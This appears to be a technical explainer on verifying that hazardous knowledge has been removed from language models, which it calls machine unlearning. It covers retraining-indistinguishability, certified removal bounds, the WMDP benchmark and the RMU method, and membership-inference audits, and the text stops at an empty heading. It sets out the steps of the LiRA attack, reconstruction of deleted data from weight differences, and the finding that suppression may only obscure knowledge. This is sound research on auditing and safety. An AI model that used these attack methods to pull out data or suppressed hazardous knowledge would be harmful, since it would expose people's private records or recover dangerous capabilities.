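# Retraining-indistinguishability as a standard for verifying that hazardous knowledge has been removed from language models

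## What does it mean for a language model to have unlearned something?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove something a trained model has learned without retraining it from scratch. The idea comes from privacy law and data deletion. People asked organisations to delete their records, some of which had already been used to train a model. More recently, researchers have applied the idea to hazardous knowledge in language models, meaning knowledge that could materially help someone cause mass harm.

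A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, that together predict what comes next in a piece of text. Training sets these numbers. In pretraining, an algorithm goes through an enormous body of text, the training data, and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to give the word that actually comes next a higher probability. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on a smaller, chosen set of text. It can teach a model to hold a conversation or refuse certain requests.

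Training on a document slightly changes many parameters, and each parameter is affected by many documents, so no document is stored in one place where someone could later find it. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) warn in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that there is no clean way to locate and delete one training example inside a model. A developer can instead train a new model on data that never contained the example.

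Suppose a developer wants to remove the influence of 200 particular scientific papers from a model. Those papers are the forget set, a precisely specified part of the training data. The rest of the training data is the retain set. A model trained from scratch on the retain set alone is the retrained reference, the model the developer would have had if the 200 papers had never been included. Training this reference is usually impractical. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, call even partial retraining prohibitively expensive for models with billions or trillions of parameters. An unlearning method therefore starts from the existing model and tries to match the retrained reference with less computation.

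Training also involves chance, so two runs on identical data produce different models. The strict standard, called retraining-indistinguishability, therefore requires the unlearned model and the retrained reference to have nearly the same probability distribution over possible models.

### From deletion requests to dangerous knowledge

Machine unlearning takes its name from Cao and Yang's 2015 paper, *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. Privacy was one of their motives. The EU's highest court had recently recognised a "right to be forgotten", and by October 2014 Google had removed 171,183 links under the ruling. Cao and Yang also wanted to repair security software after an attacker had added false examples to its training data, and to correct recommendations spoiled by stray entries.

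Cao and Yang's method works for models that depend on the data only through a few sums. A simple spam filter, for instance, may need only counts of how many spam and non-spam messages contain each word. Subtracting one message from those counts and recomputing gives exactly the filter that retraining without it would have produced. For one detector of malicious JavaScript, retraining took over a day and unlearning took less than a second. Cao and Yang were already using retraining as the reference, since they judged the completeness of unlearning by how consistently the altered system agreed with a retrained one, whether or not the two gave correct answers. The method does not work for language models, because their training is a long series of adjustments, each dependent on the ones before.

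Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the *Right to erasure ('right to be forgotten')*, requires whoever controls personal data to erase it "without undue delay" when the person concerned has grounds to ask. Bogen and colleagues point out that people still dispute whether this duty extends to models trained on the data, although papers on unlearning often assume it does.

*Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) counts a record as deleted from a model only if the resulting model has the same probability distribution as one trained without that record. The work began after UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records of half a million volunteers, emailed one of the team to say that some participants had withdrawn and that researchers could no longer use their data. Researchers had already trained thousands of models on the Biobank's records.

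In all of these cases, someone can point to what should be deleted. Dangerous knowledge is different, and *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which brought unlearning to it, started from a subject instead of a list of records. WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a set of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Publishing a test of real weapons knowledge would have been hazardous, so the questions cover material that leads up to that knowledge, is closely related to it or is one component of it. For example, research on making known pathogens more transmissible stands in for the design of new viruses. Li and colleagues checked the proxy only in biology, using 122 questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. One model's accuracy on those questions was similar to its accuracy on the public ones, both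 before and after unlearning.

The same paper introduced an unlearning method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). As a model reads, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers, the activations, which later layers use to work out a response. RMU fine-tunes the model to scramble these activations when the text is hazardous and to leave them alone otherwise. It does so by minimising a loss with two terms, each averaged over many texts:

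loss = ‖h_new(hazardous text) − c·u‖² + α·‖h_new(ordinary text) − h_old(ordinary text)‖²

Here h_old and h_new are the activations at one chosen layer before and after the change, u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far to push the activations along u, and α sets the weight on preserving everything else. The first term pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a meaningless point, and the second penalises any change in the activations for ordinary text. Training updates only three of the model's layers.

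On Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy on the biology questions fell from about 65% to about 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The overall score on MMLU, a broad exam-style test of general knowledge, dropped by only about a point, but the model also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security.

Li and colleagues also borrowed the older terms, but used them loosely. Their hazardous biology text was a collection of papers chosen for their subject, not a documented part of Zephyr's training data. Their ordinary text was Wikitext, a collection drawn from Wikipedia, which is far from all of the remaining training data. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026), which uses RMU as a baseline, still calls the WMDP papers the "forget set" and Wikitext the "retain set". Neither meets the strict definition of its name,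 and no retrained reference corresponds to them.

### Three aims under one name

"Unlearning" now covers at least three aims: deleting the influence of specified data, stopping certain outputs, and removing a capability. If a model says it cannot help when a user asks how laboratories rebuild a virus from its genetic sequence, has it unlearned the answer?

If the aim is to delete the influence of 200 named papers, we can't judge the refusal without knowing what the retrained reference would do. Textbooks and encyclopedia articles in the retain set may well cover the same ground, so the reference would answer the question, perhaps less fully. A model that refuses is then further from the standard than one that answers as the reference would. Bogen and colleagues make the same point with a telephone number. A model retrained without any document containing the number may still produce it, because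 it has learned from other numbers what telephone numbers look like.

A company that only wants to keep certain text off its users' screens needs much less. It is enough for the model to refuse, as long as it also refuses when the user rewords the question or switches to another language. The company could fine-tune the model to decline, or place a filter between the model and the user, which leaves the parameters unchanged. The model may still hold everything in the 200 papers. A change that stops a model from showing knowledge its parameters still hold is called suppression.

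Removing the capability requires more than making the model refuse. The model must be unable to help even when it attempts an answer, regardless of which documents taught it. The removal must therefore cover what it learned from the textbooks in the retain set as well as from the 200 papers, and whatever it could piece together from neighbouring subjects. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) attributes the main difficulty to the way a capability grows out of several basic competencies in combination, which makes it very hard to trace to particular training examples. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) sets a similar standard. Ideally, an unlearned model could not show the unwanted behaviour even under knowledge-extraction attacks, in unfamiliar situations such as foreign languages, or after a small amount of fine-tuning.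 The report adds that existing methods often fall short.

Achieving one aim doesn't guarantee the other. A developer could perfectly delete the 200 papers and the model could still be competent in virology, because it also learned from textbooks. A model could also lose all its skill in virology but still recite the acknowledgements page of one of the papers, which would be a failure of deletion but wouldn't worry any biosecurity expert.

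### The dispute over the word

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for the deletion of a precisely specified forget set, with success measured against the retrained reference. They would call other methods suppression, editing, obfuscation or alignment, depending on what each one does. In their view, WMDP measures the suppression of a capability, and RMU obfuscates a model's internal representations.

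One argument for defining unlearning as equivalence to retraining without the forget set is that the contents of a forget set are a matter of fact, whereas someone has to decide what "forget how to make bombs" covers. It could mean withholding only step-by-step instructions, or a good deal of ordinary chemistry as well. Another argument is that researchers who say "unlearning" seem to promise equivalence to retraining, but often report only that the model stopped giving the reference answers. A model that refuses every question would score very well on that measure, while a retrained model might not, since it could still give partly correct answers based on its remaining training data.

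The best objection is that policy-driven removal is unlearning too. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that, in ordinary language, making a model forget something includes preventing unsafe answers and removing knowledge of a subject, that these goals matter in practice, and that many of the methods need no access to the training data. One could add that someone who worries about engineered pathogens has no reason to care which document taught the model, so a definition based on documents leaves out what that person wants removed. Researchers commonly use the term this broadly too. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, divides methods into those intended for removal and those intended for suppression, and counts both as unlearning. *Less is More* (2026) lists personal data, high-risk knowledge and the suppression of whole topics or capabilities among the field's targets.

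Yoon and colleagues reply that they accept the goals but object to a shared label that hides which guarantee a method offers. They would accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning", so long as each qualifier also specifies what counts as evidence. That seems the workable outcome, since the broad usage is unlikely to go away. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) already does something similar, separating data deletion from behavioural suppression and from parameter changes. The survey also points out that a request to remove a fact or a capability need not identify any training data, because the knowledge may come from records that nobody can list.

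### Testing from outside and from inside

How an examiner can check a claim of unlearning depends on their access to the model. In a black-box test, the examiner sees only the finished model's outputs, including the probabilities it assigns to possible answers if the developer provides them. In a weight-access test, the examiner can read or change the model's parameters or internal activations. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) relates these levels of access to how deeply unlearning changes the model. It treats behavioural suppression as effective against someone who can only query the model under standard conditions, though unusual prompts or other ways of generating text may bring the knowledge back.

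Li and colleagues used both kinds of test on their own method, RMU. Their multiple-choice questions are a black-box test, because they need only the probability the model gives to each of the four options. To test the model's internals, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to predict the right answer from the model's activations. They trained the probes on half of the questions and tested them on the other half, where the probes did only slightly better than guessing. This is better evidence of unlearning than a low score on the questions, because the probes might well have found the answers if the model still contained them but didn't output them. But it shows only that one simple kind of classifier could recover little. Li and colleagues concede that RMU, which alters only three layers, "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". They also excluded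 attackers who retrain the model from their threat model, arguing that a company serving a closed model can always apply RMU last, just before release.

Retraining-indistinguishability is meant to give stronger assurance than any of these tests, but it was designed for deleting specific, identifiable records. Can it also be used to verify that a language model has lost hazardous knowledge? If so, would an examiner need to see the model's answers, its weights, or the records of its training?

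## What does certified removal guarantee?

A procedure counts as exact unlearning if the model it produces has exactly the same probability distribution as the retrained reference. The surest way to achieve this is to train the reference itself. Exact methods that need less compute organise the training in advance so that each document affects only part of the system.

The usual example is SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated training), which Bourtoule and colleagues introduced in 2021. The developer splits the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each one and combines the models' predictions, for instance by a vote. A document in shard 7 influenced only model 7, so deleting it means retraining only model 7. To shorten that retraining, the developer trains each model on its shard one slice at a time and saves a copy after every slice. Retraining can then start from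 the last copy saved before the document was used in training.

The compute saved depends on where the unwanted documents are. Suppose a developer has 20 shards and must delete 200 papers. If all 200 are in one shard, removing them takes about a twentieth of the compute of full retraining. If they are scattered at random, the chance that any given shard contains none of them is 0.95 to the power of 200, or less than 1 in 28,000, so the developer will almost certainly have to retrain all 20 models. With more shards, each retraining takes less compute, but *SoK* points out that each model then learns from less data and the developer has more models to train and maintain.

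Lizzo and Heck consider SISA rarely practical for language models because it needs a specialised training pipeline and far more storage. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that it also can't help with a model already trained in the ordinary way. Even where SISA works, the result matches a SISA system trained without the papers, which may be weaker than a single model trained on the whole retain set.

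### Close instead of exact

Chuan Guo and colleagues proposed certified removal in 2020. It accepts a close match to retraining, provided that someone can prove how close. Write D for the training data, F for the forget set and D∖F for the retain set. A is the training algorithm, and U is the unlearning procedure, which takes the trained model, the data and the forget set and returns a new model. *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025) sets out the condition as two inequalities, which must hold for every set S of possible models:

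Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ S] + δ

Pr[A(D∖F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] + δ

The set S can contain all models with a given property, such as being able to recite the acknowledgements page of a deleted paper. If retraining never produces such a model, the first inequality limits the probability that unlearning produces one to at most δ. If retraining produces such a model with probability 1%, unlearning does so with probability at most e^ε × 1% + δ. When ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact.

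The second inequality is needed because the first can hold even when the two procedures' outputs can sometimes be told apart. Suppose retraining produces a model that answers virology questions in half of all runs and one that refuses in the other half, while the unlearning procedure always produces a model that refuses. The first inequality holds at ε = 1, because 1 is less than 2.72 × 0.5. But anyone who sees a model that answers can be sure the unlearning procedure did not make it. The second inequality excludes this case because it would require 0.5 ≤ 0 + δ, which is false for any δ below 0.5.

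The parameters ε and δ describe a randomised procedure, not a single file of weights. For example, a developer could retrain from scratch but, with probability 1 in 100,000, return the original model unchanged. This procedure meets the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.00001, even though it sometimes removes nothing. Conversely, a procedure with no guarantee might happen to return weights that retraining could easily have produced. The certificate therefore depends on the developer having run the certified procedure, and a dishonest developer might forge the record of it.

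### Three choices of reference

The inequalities above compare the unlearned model with a retrained one. This is a problem when training is deterministic, as it is for many simple models. Retraining then always gives the same parameters, but an unlearning procedure that adds random noise will almost never produce exactly those parameters. If S contains only those parameters, the second inequality fails, however small the noise.

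Sekhari and colleagues avoided the problem in 2021 by running the unlearning procedure on both models being compared. In their definition, as restated in *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), the reference is a model retrained on the retain set and then passed through the unlearner with an empty forget set. If the unlearner adds noise, the reference receives the same kind of noise. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (Zou, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) describes this reference as a randomised version of the retrained model.

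A still looser definition allows any reference algorithm that is given only the retain set. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition. The other two are special cases of it, in which the reference algorithm is either retraining or retraining followed by the unlearner with an empty forget set.

The choice of definition matters because the looser ones allow a useless model to pass. An unlearner that sets every parameter to zero gives the same result whatever was in the forget set, so it satisfies both Sekhari's definition and the any-algorithm definition with ε = 0, but it fails the comparison with ordinary retraining. The deletion guarantee is sound, because the blank model contains nothing from the deleted papers. However, a certificate under these definitions doesn't show that the model behaves as the retrained reference would,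 so someone has to measure separately whether it still works. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) makes the same caveat about usefulness.

### How much could a detector learn?

The parameter ε is easier to judge as a limit on how well an examiner can detect unlearning. The examiner receives one model and must decide whether it came from the unlearning procedure or from the reference. Let S be the set of models the examiner labels "unlearned". The false-positive rate is the probability that a reference model falls in S, and the true-positive rate is the probability that an unlearned model does.

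The first inequality gives one cap on the true-positive rate:

true positives ≤ e^ε × false positives + δ

Applying the second inequality to the models outside S gives another:

true positives ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − false positives − δ)

The smaller of the two caps applies. With a false-positive rate of 1% and a negligible δ, the first cap at ε = 1 is 2.72 × 1%, so the examiner can catch at most about 2.7% of unlearned models. At ε = 5, e^ε is about 148 and the first cap exceeds 100%, so the second cap sets the limit, at about 99.3%. The last column below shows how often the best possible examiner could be right if a coin toss decided which kind of model to send.

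| ε | Most true positives at 1% false positives | Best accuracy on a fifty-fifty guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73.1% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

A certificate at ε = 5 is therefore a real mathematical guarantee that rules out almost nothing. An examiner could tell the two kinds of model apart nearly every time without contradicting it. (The caps are upper limits, so a procedure certified at ε = 5 might in practice be much harder to detect.)

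Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, point out that the guarantee's cap applies to every test that operates on the unlearned model. It holds whether the examiner asks the model questions, reads its weights or trains it further, because each of these is a calculation that starts from the model, and no calculation can recover a difference that the model doesn't contain. This post-processing rule makes certified removal attractive for hazardous knowledge. Suppose one retrained model in 1,000 could, after any amount of clever prompting, help someone through a dangerous protocol. At ε = 1, at most about 2.7 unlearned models in 1,000 could do the same. At ε = 5, as many as about 148 in 1,000 could.

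The rule applies only to an examiner who sees the unlearned model without the original. This limit matters when the original weights are already public, because anyone who kept a copy can still use it or compare it with the unlearned model. Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite attacks that use the difference between the two models to infer or reconstruct the deleted data.

### One Newton step, and some noise

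Chuan Guo and colleagues built their method for linear models such as logistic regression, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. They added regularisation, a penalty on large weights. The loss, which measures the model's errors plus this penalty, is then convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, which training finds.

At the bottom of the bowl the gradient, or slope, is zero. Deleting some data changes the shape of the bowl and moves its lowest point, so at the old parameters the slope is no longer zero. Newton's method uses the slope and the curvature to estimate where the new lowest point is. In the form that Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, restate, the update is:

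w_new = w_old − H⁻¹ · g

Here w_old is the list of trained parameters, g is the gradient of the loss on the retain set at w_old, and H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of that loss at w_old. If the loss is exactly quadratic, as in least-squares regression, one step gives the retrained parameters. For logistic regression, the result is close to the retrained parameters, but the gradient there is not quite zero.

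A retrained model would have no leftover gradient, so an examiner who measured it could detect the shortcut, and its direction might reveal something about the deleted records. Guo and colleagues therefore add a random linear term to the loss during the original training, which makes the gradient of the ordinary loss at the trained model a random vector instead of zero. After the Newton step, the leftover gradient only shifts that vector slightly. *Beyond Uniform Deletion* explains that an upper bound on the size of the leftover gradient determines how much randomness is needed. If the random term is large compared with the greatest possible shift, nobody can reliably tell a shifted vector from an unshifted one.

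The proof works only if the bound is small, and two recent results show how that can fail even for models of this kind. Zou and colleagues found that when a model has about as many parameters as training examples, a single Newton step is unreliable even for deleting one example, but two steps are enough for a small, fixed number of deletions. Guo and Cao (2026), in *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, studied deletions that are not a random sample, as earlier Newton methods implicitly assume they are. When the deletions concentrate on one topic or class, the retained data no longer resembles the original data, so the Newton step is less accurate and the procedure has to add more noise. A forget set made up entirely of virology papers is about as biased as a deletion can be. In their experiment on a small image classifier, performance fell further behind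 the retrained model as the deletions became more biased. Their remedy is to take several shorter steps, each confined to a region where the quadratic approximation is reliable.

### What the noise costs

A model that consists of one number illustrates the trade-off. The number is the average of 1,000 people's values, each between 0 and 1, and one person asks the owner to delete theirs. The average minimises a sum of squares, so a Newton step would give the exact new average and leave no error for noise to mask. In this example, the owner instead leaves the average unchanged and only adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. The reference is the retrained average with the same kind of noise added, as in Sekhari's definition.

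Basaran and colleagues use a standard formula for the noise:

σ = (Δ/ε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Δ is the greatest possible distance between the existing model and the retrained one. Deleting one of 1,000 numbers can move the average by at most 0.001, so Δ is 0.001. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the square root is about 4.8, so σ is about 0.005. An average of 0.500 would usually come out between 0.495 and 0.505, an error most people could accept.

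Now 100 people ask for deletion. If all of their numbers were 1 and all the others were 0, removing them would move the average by 0.1. The noise must be large enough to hide this worst case, so σ rises to about 0.5. The published average would then be wrong by more than 0.5 in about three runs out of ten. The removal is still certified, but because the true average lies between 0 and 1, errors that large make the published average nearly useless.

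Developers can also add noise at the start, by training with differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the result. Certified removal takes its inequalities from differential privacy, and Guo and Cao note that a model trained this way already satisfies them, so the developer can leave it unchanged when someone asks for a deletion. This holds for models of any size, including language models. But the limit weakens as the number of records to be removed grows. With δ = 0, a guarantee of ε = 1 for each paper becomes ε = 200 for 200 papers, which is too weak to be useful.

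With more parameters there is also more noise in total. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) proves a bound of the form √(a² + σ²d) on the expected distance between the noisy model and the best model for the retain set, where a is the distance before adding noise, σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each parameter, and d is the number of parameters. A single average has a d of 1, while a language model with 7 billion parameters has a √d of about 84,000, so the same σ moves the model about 84,000 times as far. The damage depends on how sensitive the model is in each direction, but the noise can avoid the sensitive directions only if the proof allows it.

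### Networks with many low points

The Newton argument assumes that the loss has a single lowest point. A neural network's loss is non-convex and has many low points, so retraining may end at one far from where a Newton step would lead. The assumption matters in practice, since Sarmasarkar and colleagues detected heavy leakage when they audited a Newton-type method in a non-convex setting, which its proof does not cover.

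Koloskova and colleagues found a way around this that assumes nothing about the shape of the loss. Their method, noisy fine-tuning, runs as follows:

1. Clip the trained model, which means shrinking its list of parameters if its total length exceeds a chosen radius C₀. Any two clipped models are then at most 2C₀ apart.
2. Fine-tune on the retain set. Clip each gradient to a length of at most C₁, and add Gaussian noise to every parameter after each step.
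3. Finish with ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set, without noise. This can't weaken the guarantee, because it uses none of the deleted data.

The proof imagines the same procedure starting from the original model and from a retrained one. Clipping limits how far apart they begin and how much farther each step can push them, and the accumulated noise blurs the difference. In the version that clips gradients and has no weight decay, T noisy steps with learning rate γ give the guarantee if the variance of the noise is:

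σ² = 9 ln(1/δ) · (C₀ + C₁γT)² / (ε²T)

The noise required per step is smallest when the number of steps is T = C₀/(C₁γ), because fewer steps leave less time to mask the initial gap and more steps let the gradients widen it. With both radii, C₀ and C₁, set to 1, a learning rate γ of 0.01, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, this gives 100 steps, each adding noise with a standard deviation of about 2 to every parameter. By comparison, the clipped model's whole parameter vector has a norm of at most 1. A smaller learning rate reduces the noise per step but requires more steps.

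Unsurprisingly, accuracy suffers. Dolgova and Stich applied plain noisy fine-tuning to ViT-Tiny, a small image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy fell from 88% to below 20% (random guessing would score 10%), and 300 further steps of ordinary fine-tuning did not restore it.

They also argue that some loss of this kind is unavoidable for certificates that cover every possible starting point. Suppose T steps of noisy fine-tuning turn a trained model into a good unlearned one. Because the guarantee holds for any two starting points, the same T steps must also turn a network with random parameters into a model that is nearly as good. That amounts to training from scratch, so T can't be much smaller than the number of steps that retraining needs. The argument works only if the number of steps is fixed in advance and ε is small. But a certificate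 with a large ε guarantees little. At ε = 5, a 1% chance of a bad result from the trained model is compatible with a 100% chance from the random one.

Dolgova and Stich's solution adds noise to one block of parameters at a time, so each step disturbs only part of the network. It also estimates how far apart the original and retrained models really are, instead of allowing for any starting point. With these changes, a network made to forget one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes scored 83.4% on test images, compared with 86.1% for full retraining. Unlearning took 0.85 minutes, while retraining took 46.

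Dolgova and Stich estimated the distance between models by training ten pairs, each with one model trained on the original data and one trained with part of that data replaced. Their certificate holds only if the real distance is no greater than this estimate, and they recommend recalibrating whenever the kind of deletion changes substantially. Calibration takes modest compute for a small image network, and many later deletions can reuse it, but for a large language model, ten pairs of training runs would take far more compute than the single retraining that unlearning was supposed to avoid.

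In Mu and Klabjan's rewind-to-delete, the developer goes back to a copy of the model saved partway through training, continues training from there on the retain set alone, and adds Gaussian noise once, at the end. Going back further takes more computation but leaves less of the deleted data's influence for the noise to hide. Sarmasarkar and colleagues note that the formal analysis covers only full-batch training, in which every step uses the whole dataset. Developers train language models on small batches, so the proof as it stands doesn't apply to those models.

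### Certifying without the original data

All of these methods use the retain set. The person who wants to remove something often doesn't have it, for instance because another company trained the model or has since deleted the data. Basaran and colleagues offer a certificate that instead uses a surrogate dataset resembling the original.

The method starts from the Newton step, which needs a gradient and a curvature for the retain set. The forget set is enough to compute the gradient, because the gradients of all the training examples add up to zero at the trained parameters, so the total for the retained examples is the negative of the total for the forgotten ones. The method estimates the curvature by measuring it on the surrogate data and subtracting the forget set's contribution. The result is less accurate than a true Newton step, so the method adds more noise, and the amount increases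 with the total variation distance between the surrogate and original data. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event.

The method still needs the forget set, and its proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which rules out neural networks. The proof also assumes that someone knows the exact distance between the original and surrogate datasets. Basaran and colleagues acknowledge that practical versions have to approximate this distance, which may weaken the guarantees, and they propose an estimate that uses only the model and the surrogate data. The obvious way to check that estimate is against the original data, but the method is meant for cases where that data is unavailable. RMU's use of Wikitext in place of an unknown training corpus is only superficially similar, because nobody has bounded how far Wikitext is from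 the data that trained Zephyr-7B.

### How large a model has anyone certified?

Koloskova and colleagues tested noisy fine-tuning on networks of about 4,000 and 20,000 parameters, and on the final layer of a larger network whose other layers they froze. Dolgova and Stich tested larger networks: a handwritten-digit classifier with 4.36 million parameters, ViT-Tiny, and ResNet-18, a common image classifier with about 11 million parameters. These appear to be the largest ordinarily trained networks with a published removal certificate that covers every parameter, and their certificates depend on the estimated distance described above. Zephyr-7B, a small language model, is about 600 times the size of ResNet-18.

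There seems to be no such certificate for language models. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (July 2026) states that the existing guarantees "do not transfer to full-parameter language models". *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (October 2026) reviews the methods with formal guarantees, including the clipping approach for non-convex losses and several methods that require a strongly convex loss. It argues that the field should stop treating indistinguishability from retraining as its main goal and start from requirements on a model's outputs.

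A developer can get a guarantee for part of a language model more easily than for the whole model. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* describes methods that apply the SISA principle only to small trainable components added to an existing model. Retraining one of these components exactly takes little compute, but the guarantee covers only the data used to train the added components. It doesn't cover what the underlying model learned in pretraining, where most knowledge of virology would come from.

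Certification can also mean setting an upper limit on how often a system still produces an unwanted concept, as *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) does for image generators. The method tests a sample of prompts, counts the failures and adds margins for sampling error and for mistakes by the classifiers that judge the images. For sampling error alone, 1,000 prompts would give a margin of about four percentage points at 95% confidence. This kind of certificate describes a finished system, which may be what a safety team wants, but its ε is a margin of error and involves no comparison with a retrained model. The limit holds only for prompts like those in the test.

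### Can altered inputs get around a certificate?

Hsu and colleagues claim to have found a gap in certified removal itself. They start from an image in the forget set and change it very slightly. Sometimes the unlearned classifier still labels the altered image correctly and a retrained one doesn't. They call this residual knowledge, and measure it for each image as a ratio:

r = Pr[unlearned model labels an altered copy correctly] / Pr[retrained model labels it correctly]

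A ratio above 1 suggests that the unlearned model has kept some knowledge of the forgotten data. A ResNet-18 that was supposed to forget half the images in one class of CIFAR-10 showed residual knowledge of over 7% of those images when they were altered very slightly. Hsu and colleagues conclude that such disagreement between unlearned and retrained models is inevitable for high-dimensional inputs, even when the models satisfy the (ε, δ) guarantee.

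Despite appearances, this is consistent with the rule that no test can exceed the certified cap. Altering some images, showing them to the model and counting the correct labels is a calculation on the model, so the post-processing rule covers it. The rule still applies if the examiner trains a reference model for comparison, because that gives no information about where the examined model came from. Hsu and colleagues themselves accept that indistinguishability holds after any post-processing.

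Their theoretical case depends on an invalid step. They prove that the likelihoods of a model under unlearning and under retraining differ by more than a factor of e^(2ε) with probability at most 2δ/(1 − e^(−ε)), then treat this upper bound as the probability that such a difference occurs. But full retraining satisfies the definition for every ε and δ, and it never produces such a difference. The bound is also tiny, about 3 in 100,000 at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001.

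Hsu and colleagues also write that under exact unlearning the two models would be identical and could not disagree, but exact unlearning only makes the models' distributions identical. Two fair dice have the same distribution and usually show different numbers. Similarly, two networks retrained independently on the same retain set would disagree about some altered images. Measuring r between pairs of retrained models would be the natural control, but Hsu and colleagues set the retrained model's ratio to exactly 1 by definition.

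The experiments are still informative about the methods they tested. If an unlearned model recognises altered copies of forgotten images more often than retrained models do, across repeated runs, then some knowledge of those images remains. Several of the methods have no certificate, and others have proofs that assume a single best solution, which a ResNet may not have. Noisy gradient descent, the method most like noisy fine-tuning, left less residual knowledge than the same training without noise. The results also show a weakness in a less demanding kind of certificate, which compares the models' outputs only on the original training images and so does not cover altered ones.

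A certificate that covers the whole model applies to altered images. If an examiner ran a certified procedure many times and this test exceeded the cap by more than chance could explain, the certificate would be false. The cause would be a mistake in the proof, an assumption that didn't hold, or a bug in the code.

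## How do membership-inference audits test a claim of forgetting?

An audit gives a lower limit on ε, whereas a certificate gives a proven upper limit. The auditor attacks the models that an unlearning procedure produces, usually with a form of membership inference, which is guessing whether a given example was in a model's training data. The auditor then counts how often the attack succeeds and calculates the smallest ε that would allow that much success. Most unlearning methods have no certificate, so an audit may be the only way to estimate ε for them.

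### Was this example in the training data?

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines membership inference as a game. A challenger trains a model, then tosses a coin to decide whether to give the attacker an example from the training data or a fresh one from the same source. The attacker may query the model and must say whether the example came from the training data.

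The simplest attack uses the loss, which for a classifier is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so the attacker labels an example a member if its loss is below some threshold. This attack was about 60% accurate against a CIFAR-10 classifier. Carlini and colleagues then looked at the 1% of images with the lowest losses, where the attacker should be most confident of having found training images. The attack was correct for 48% of them, slightly worse than chance, because some images are easy and a model gives them a low loss whether or not it was trained on them. It correctly labeled all of the 1% of images with the highest losses as non-members.

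An attack's average accuracy can hide whether it exposes anyone. Carlini and colleagues compare an attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else with an attack that is right 50.05% of the time about each person. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first exposes anyone. The researchers therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. By that measure, the loss attack found 0.0% of the training images.

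### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues' own attack, LiRA (Likelihood Ratio Attack), compares the model's response to an example with the way other models respond to that same example:

1. Train many models, known as shadow models, on random samples of similar data, so that half of them train on the example and half don't.
2. Record the probability p that each shadow model gives to the correct label, and convert it to a score, ln(p/(1 − p)). The conversion spreads out probabilities close to 0 or 1 and makes the scores roughly bell-shaped.
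3. Fit one Gaussian curve to the scores from models that trained on the example, and another to the scores from models that didn't.
4. Compute the same score for the model under attack, and divide the height of the "trained" curve at that point by the height of the "untrained" curve. Say "member" if the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold.

Suppose the scores of shadow models that trained on a certain photograph average 4, the scores of those that did not average 1, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The model under attack gives the correct label a probability of 97%, which is a score of about 3.5. That score is about 20 times (e³) as likely from a model that trained on the photograph as from one that did not. If the photograph were easier and both averages were 4, the attacker would learn nothing from the same 97%.

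At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 8.4% of the CIFAR-10 training images, while the loss attack identified none. LiRA's average accuracy was only slightly higher, at 63.8% compared with 59.4%. LiRA used 256 shadow models, each of which took about six minutes to train. Each image was in half of the training sets, so the same models could be used to test every image.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that a likelihood ratio gives the best test at any given false-positive rate. However, the lemma applies to the exact distributions of whole models. LiRA summarizes each model with a single score and approximates each distribution with a bell curve, so a better attack may exist.

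LiRA's effectiveness also depends on how the developer trained the model. Jebreel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, found it much weaker against models trained with standard techniques to prevent overfitting. The examples it flagged at very low false-positive rates also varied widely between training runs, although its ranking of examples by vulnerability was steadier. If LiRA can barely detect training data in the original model, an unlearning procedure that does nothing will appear to work. An auditor should therefore attack the original model too and compare the results.

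### Adapting the attack to unlearning

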